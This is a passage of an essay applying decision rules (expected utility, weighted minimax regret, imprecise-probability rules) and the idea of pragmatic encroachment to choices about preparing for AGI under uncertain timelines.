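Suppose someone deciding whether to invest gives equal weight to five views. On one view AGI is near, and on the other four it is far away. To find the expected utility of each option, she multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. The expected utility is 3/5 for investing and 1 for not investing, so by this method she shouldn't invest.

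Investing costs her 1 if AGI is far away and gains her 2 if it is near. In general, if $p$ is the probability that AGI is near, investing has the higher expected utility when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{cost if AGI is far away}}{\text{gain if AGI is near}}$$

With Davidson's payoffs, investing makes sense only if the probability that AGI is near is above one third. If two of the five views had been that AGI was near, she should have invested.

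The next table shows how large the gain must be, compared with the cost, before various forecasters should invest. (The sceptical essay's figure is for 2032 and Chappell's is for five years, while the others are for ten.)

| Forecast | Chance that AGI is near | Gain needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical essay | under 0.1% | over 999 |
| Chappell's minimum | 1% | 99 |
| Ben | 4% | 24 |
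| Anna | 33% | 2 |
| Kokotajlo | 76% | 0.3 |

Ben is confident that AGI is far away, but he should still take any measure whose benefit if AGI is near would be more than 24 times what it would waste if AGI is far away. People need a confident forecast of early AGI to justify preparing only if the preparations could waste far more than they could gain.

### Minimising regret

Davidson then applied Halpern's preferred rule, which uses regret. The regret of an option is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have. If AGI is near, not investing has a regret of 2, and if AGI is far away, investing has a regret of 1. Someone who wants to minimize her worst possible regret should therefore invest.

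The two methods disagree because expected utility adds the four late views together, while the regret rule depends only on the view on which an option does worst. Under the regret rule, four hundred late views would give the same result as four. This spares people from deciding how many versions of the late view to list, but it also lets one eccentric view determine the choice if that view counts as much as the others.

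In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) deal with this by giving each probability distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with the largest weight set to 1. They calculate an option's expected regret under each distribution, multiply it by that distribution's weight and take the largest result as the option's score. The best option has the lowest score. Davidson's example gives all five views a weight of 1. If the early view instead had a weight of $w$, not investing would score $2w$ and investing would score 1, so she should invest only if $w$ is above one half.

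When new evidence arrives, Halpern and Leung multiply each weight by the probability that its distribution gave to that evidence, then rescale the weights so that the largest is 1 again. In their example, a robot has broken either one or ten of the 1,000 cupcakes it is carrying, and a passer-by reports that the first 100 are intact. The chance of this is 90% if one cupcake is broken and about 35% if ten are, so the weight of the ten-cupcake hypothesis falls to 0.39. For AGI, if the early and late views start with equal weights, evidence that favors the late view over the early one by a Bayes factor of more than 2 is enough to reverse Davidson's result.

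Weights also help when evidence can't raise the bottom of a range. If a forecaster puts the probability of AGI within ten years at 0 to 12.5%, evidence favouring it by a factor of 100 leaves the bottom at zero but cuts that zero's weight to about 0.07. As evidence builds up, one distribution can end up with nearly all the weight, and the rule then gives the same answers as expected utility. Halpern and Leung warn that their way of updating suits only a stable process, such as repeated tosses of the same coin. AI research is not obviously stable, since its methods and budgets change.

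More strangely, adding an option can change how the rule ranks the others. Suppose Davidson's decision-maker could also start a twenty-year research programme that pays 3 if AGI is far away and loses 2 if it is near. With equal weights, the worst regret is now 3 for investing, 2 for not investing and 5 for the programme. Under the rule, she should no longer invest, although the only change is an extra option she would turn down. This can't happen if she maximises expected utility.

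### When the members of a range disagree

On one of Davidson's five views, AGI was certain to be near, and the regret rule's answer depended on that view. But his report put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 1% to 18%. Even the top of that range is below the one third needed to justify investing at the payoffs in his example, so being unsure which probability in the range is right is no reason to invest. The regret rule gives the same answer for this range, because the worst expected regret is 0.36 for not investing and 0.99 for investing.

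Suppose instead that investing pays 30 if AGI is near. The threshold falls to 1 in 30, or 3.3%, which is inside the range. At 1%, investing has an expected payoff of 0.3, and at 18% it has one of 5.4, while not investing always pays 1. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for such cases, including the first three here:

| Rule | How it works | Result |
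|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Reject an option only if some other option is better under every member | Either is allowed |
| E-admissibility | Allow an option if it is best under at least one member | Either is allowed |
| Worst-case maximising | Choose the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest | Don't invest (1 against 0.3) |
| Expected regret, equal weights | Choose the option whose highest expected regret is lowest | Invest (0.99 against 5.2) |

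If the range shrinks to a single probability, all four rules agree with expected utility.

Worst-case maximising and the regret rule give opposite answers because Davidson's table makes being unprepared for AGI no worse than having no AGI, so the worst result is a wasted investment. If the arrival of AGI is itself dangerous, we might subtract 29 from both payoffs in the "near" column. Investing then pays 1 if AGI is near, and not investing pays −28. Investing makes the same difference as before, so expected utility and regret give the same answers. But worst-case maximising now favours investing, because its lowest expected payoff is 0.01, compared with −4.2 for not investing. Anyone who uses that rule therefore has to estimate how bad AGI would be, as well as how much preparation would help.

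Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are more. For example, a half-hearted programme might yield 12 if AGI is near and 0.5 if it is far away. At any probability, either full investment or no investment is better than this programme, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality allows it because neither alternative is better across the whole range of probabilities. Troffaes uses a similar example to suggest that maximality allows too much. Tossing a fair coin to choose between full investment and none would yield an average of 15.5 if AGI is near and 0.5 if it is far away, which is never worse than the half-hearted programme.

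Both rules would let one official invest and another do nothing on the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* defends this, since people adopted sets of probabilities partly to allow for options that can't be compared. The article also reports that Elga has withdrawn part of his argument from the two bets. He had claimed that no rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both bets, but he acknowledged in an erratum that one kind of rule does, though it has odd consequences in other problems.

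Allowing people to do either is uncomfortably close to something Ord warns against in Forethought's essay. He worries that ministers who hear that experts disagree will feel free to assume whichever timeline they like. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as before because experts also find it credible that it won't. Ord adds that waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no solution, because it probably won't clear until AI is already transforming the world, when only the bluntest responses will be possible.

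### Is 1% enough?

Chappell tries to assume as little as possible. He starts with a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years and adds that nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. He concludes that the risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

His sceptical critic thinks 1% is too high, but says the conclusion would fail even at 1%. The critic argues that AI risk isn't neglected, because companies, universities and governments already work on it, and that nobody can usefully research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. How much good the extra work would do matters as much as the probability. Suppose superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, and a $1 billion research programme would remove one hundredth of that danger. The programme would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing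 the catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. American regulators commonly accept costs of around $10 million per life saved. But if the research would remove none of the danger, it would save no lives, however likely superintelligence is.

The critic thinks the research is useless because he believes present AI isn't on the path to superintelligence, and his forecast is low for the same reason. But the "near" column covers the case where superintelligence arrives within a few years. In that case it probably grew out of present AI, and research on present AI would be more useful than he allows.

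Another commenter put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at 1 in 10 million and saw no urgency. If he accepted Chappell's 1%, he would have to think superintelligence had at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction in that time, which is a confident claim about a technology nobody has seen.

Some people compare arguments like Chappell's to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is supposed to justify believing in God. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that people reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, and start to confuse themselves at around 1 in a billion. That is a good reply for the 1% figure. But the chance that a particular programme averts a catastrophe is much smaller, and the 1 in 100,000 in the example is already outside the range in which the essay says people reason well.

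The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that concrete evidence may come too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence, and recommends that policymakers use other tools for handling uncertainty alongside experts' probabilities. But an unreliable probability can still be good enough for some decisions. With a payoff of 3, every probability from 1% to 18% gave the same answer. The answer depended on where in that range the true probability lay only when the payoff was 30. A government that sets all the estimates aside and does nothing is also betting that the true probability is below the threshold for acting.

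The threshold also depends on the action being considered. A probability that justifies a research institute might not justify halting AI development, which would give up far more if AGI turned out to be distant. Chappell's earlier post *X-Risk Agnosticism* allows for this. It recommends spreading one's credence over several models, some of which put the risk of global catastrophe very high, and concludes that the risk deserves a non-trivial but not a maximal share of resources.

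### Hedging and leverage

Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge by putting more effort into early scenarios than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for those. He thinks people who already work on AI risk focus on early scenarios so heavily that they may be betting on an early date. He thinks they neglect projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. He gives the example of a book, which needs about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

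The forecast matters more for slower projects. If a project takes ten years and is useless once AGI exists, it keeps 24% of its value on Kokotajlo's forecast, 55% on Ord's and 96% on Ben's. To beat a project that has immediate results, it has to be about four times as valuable on Kokotajlo's forecast, but less than twice as valuable on Ord's. Slow projects are sometimes that much more valuable. For example, Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

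One reader of Ord's essay replied that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. He argued that fewer people are working on those scenarios now, that they are more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. He also thought that work aimed at early AGI would stay useful if AGI came late, more so than work aimed at late AGI would if it came early. But he put a 50% chance on AI research being fully automated within five years, so part of his disagreement with Ord is about how likely early AGI is.

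Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates a timeline's probability from its leverage, which it defines as the expected impact of a strategy if that timeline turns out to be correct. The two have to be multiplied together. The note compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. The danger is more neglected if automation comes early, but people have more time to build up money, staff and understanding if it comes later.

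The value of avoiding an AI takeover also depends on when AGI arrives. Forethought estimates that if humanity avoids a takeover, its future is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because very fast progress could leave a few people with most of the power. It is worth 55% to 90% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, because authoritarian countries would probably have more influence by 2045. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers can probably achieve that larger cut and should focus on early dates, while money probably does more good on somewhat later ones. Work on making the future better, rather than preventing takeover, has the most leverage if AGI is over ten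 years away. Forethought calls this a rough note, and the estimates rest on judgements about politics decades ahead.

An unlikely scenario can deserve a large share of someone's effort, but only if work on it has very high leverage. For Ben, work on AGI within ten years would need 24 times the leverage of work on later dates to matter as much as all later dates together. With five times the leverage, it would account for about 17% of what he could achieve.

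### Whether stakes can change a belief

Some philosophers think the stakes affect not only what people should do but also what they know or may accept. In a 1953 passage quoted in the abstract of *Pragmatic Encroachment*, Richard Rudner argued that scientists must decide when the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough to accept it, and that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, as forecasters do.

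Pragmatic encroachment is the view that whether someone knows something depends partly on her practical situation. Fantl and McGrath defended a version on which a person knows a claim only if her remaining doubt makes no difference to what she should do. Ben's remaining doubt about "AGI won't arrive by 2036" is 4%. When investing pays 3, the threshold for investing is 33% and his doubt makes no difference, so he could count as knowing that AGI won't arrive by then. When it pays 30, the threshold drops to 3.3%, which his doubt exceeds, so he no longer knows it, even though his evidence and his level of doubt are the same.

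Critics of pragmatic encroachment deny that what a person knows depends on the stakes. Boyd, in *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action*, thinks the main argument for encroachment confuses judgements about whether a person knows something with judgements about whether she would be acting responsibly. If so, Ben might know that AGI won't arrive by 2036 and still be irresponsible to rely on it when the stakes are high. Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, also argues against encroachment, and distinguishes it from the claim that practical considerations can be reasons for or against a belief.

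A forecaster who gives probabilities can stay out of this dispute, as long as she keeps the stakes out of her numbers. If Ben raised his 4% to 20% because early AGI would be dangerous, and a minister then multiplied the 20% by the size of the danger, they would have counted the danger twice. A sceptic makes the same mistake if she lowers her forecast because a false alarm would be expensive. The stakes can reasonably affect how long a forecaster investigates and whether she rounds her answer. Ben can say "AGI isn't coming by 2036" to a friend over dinner, but he should tell the minister 4%.
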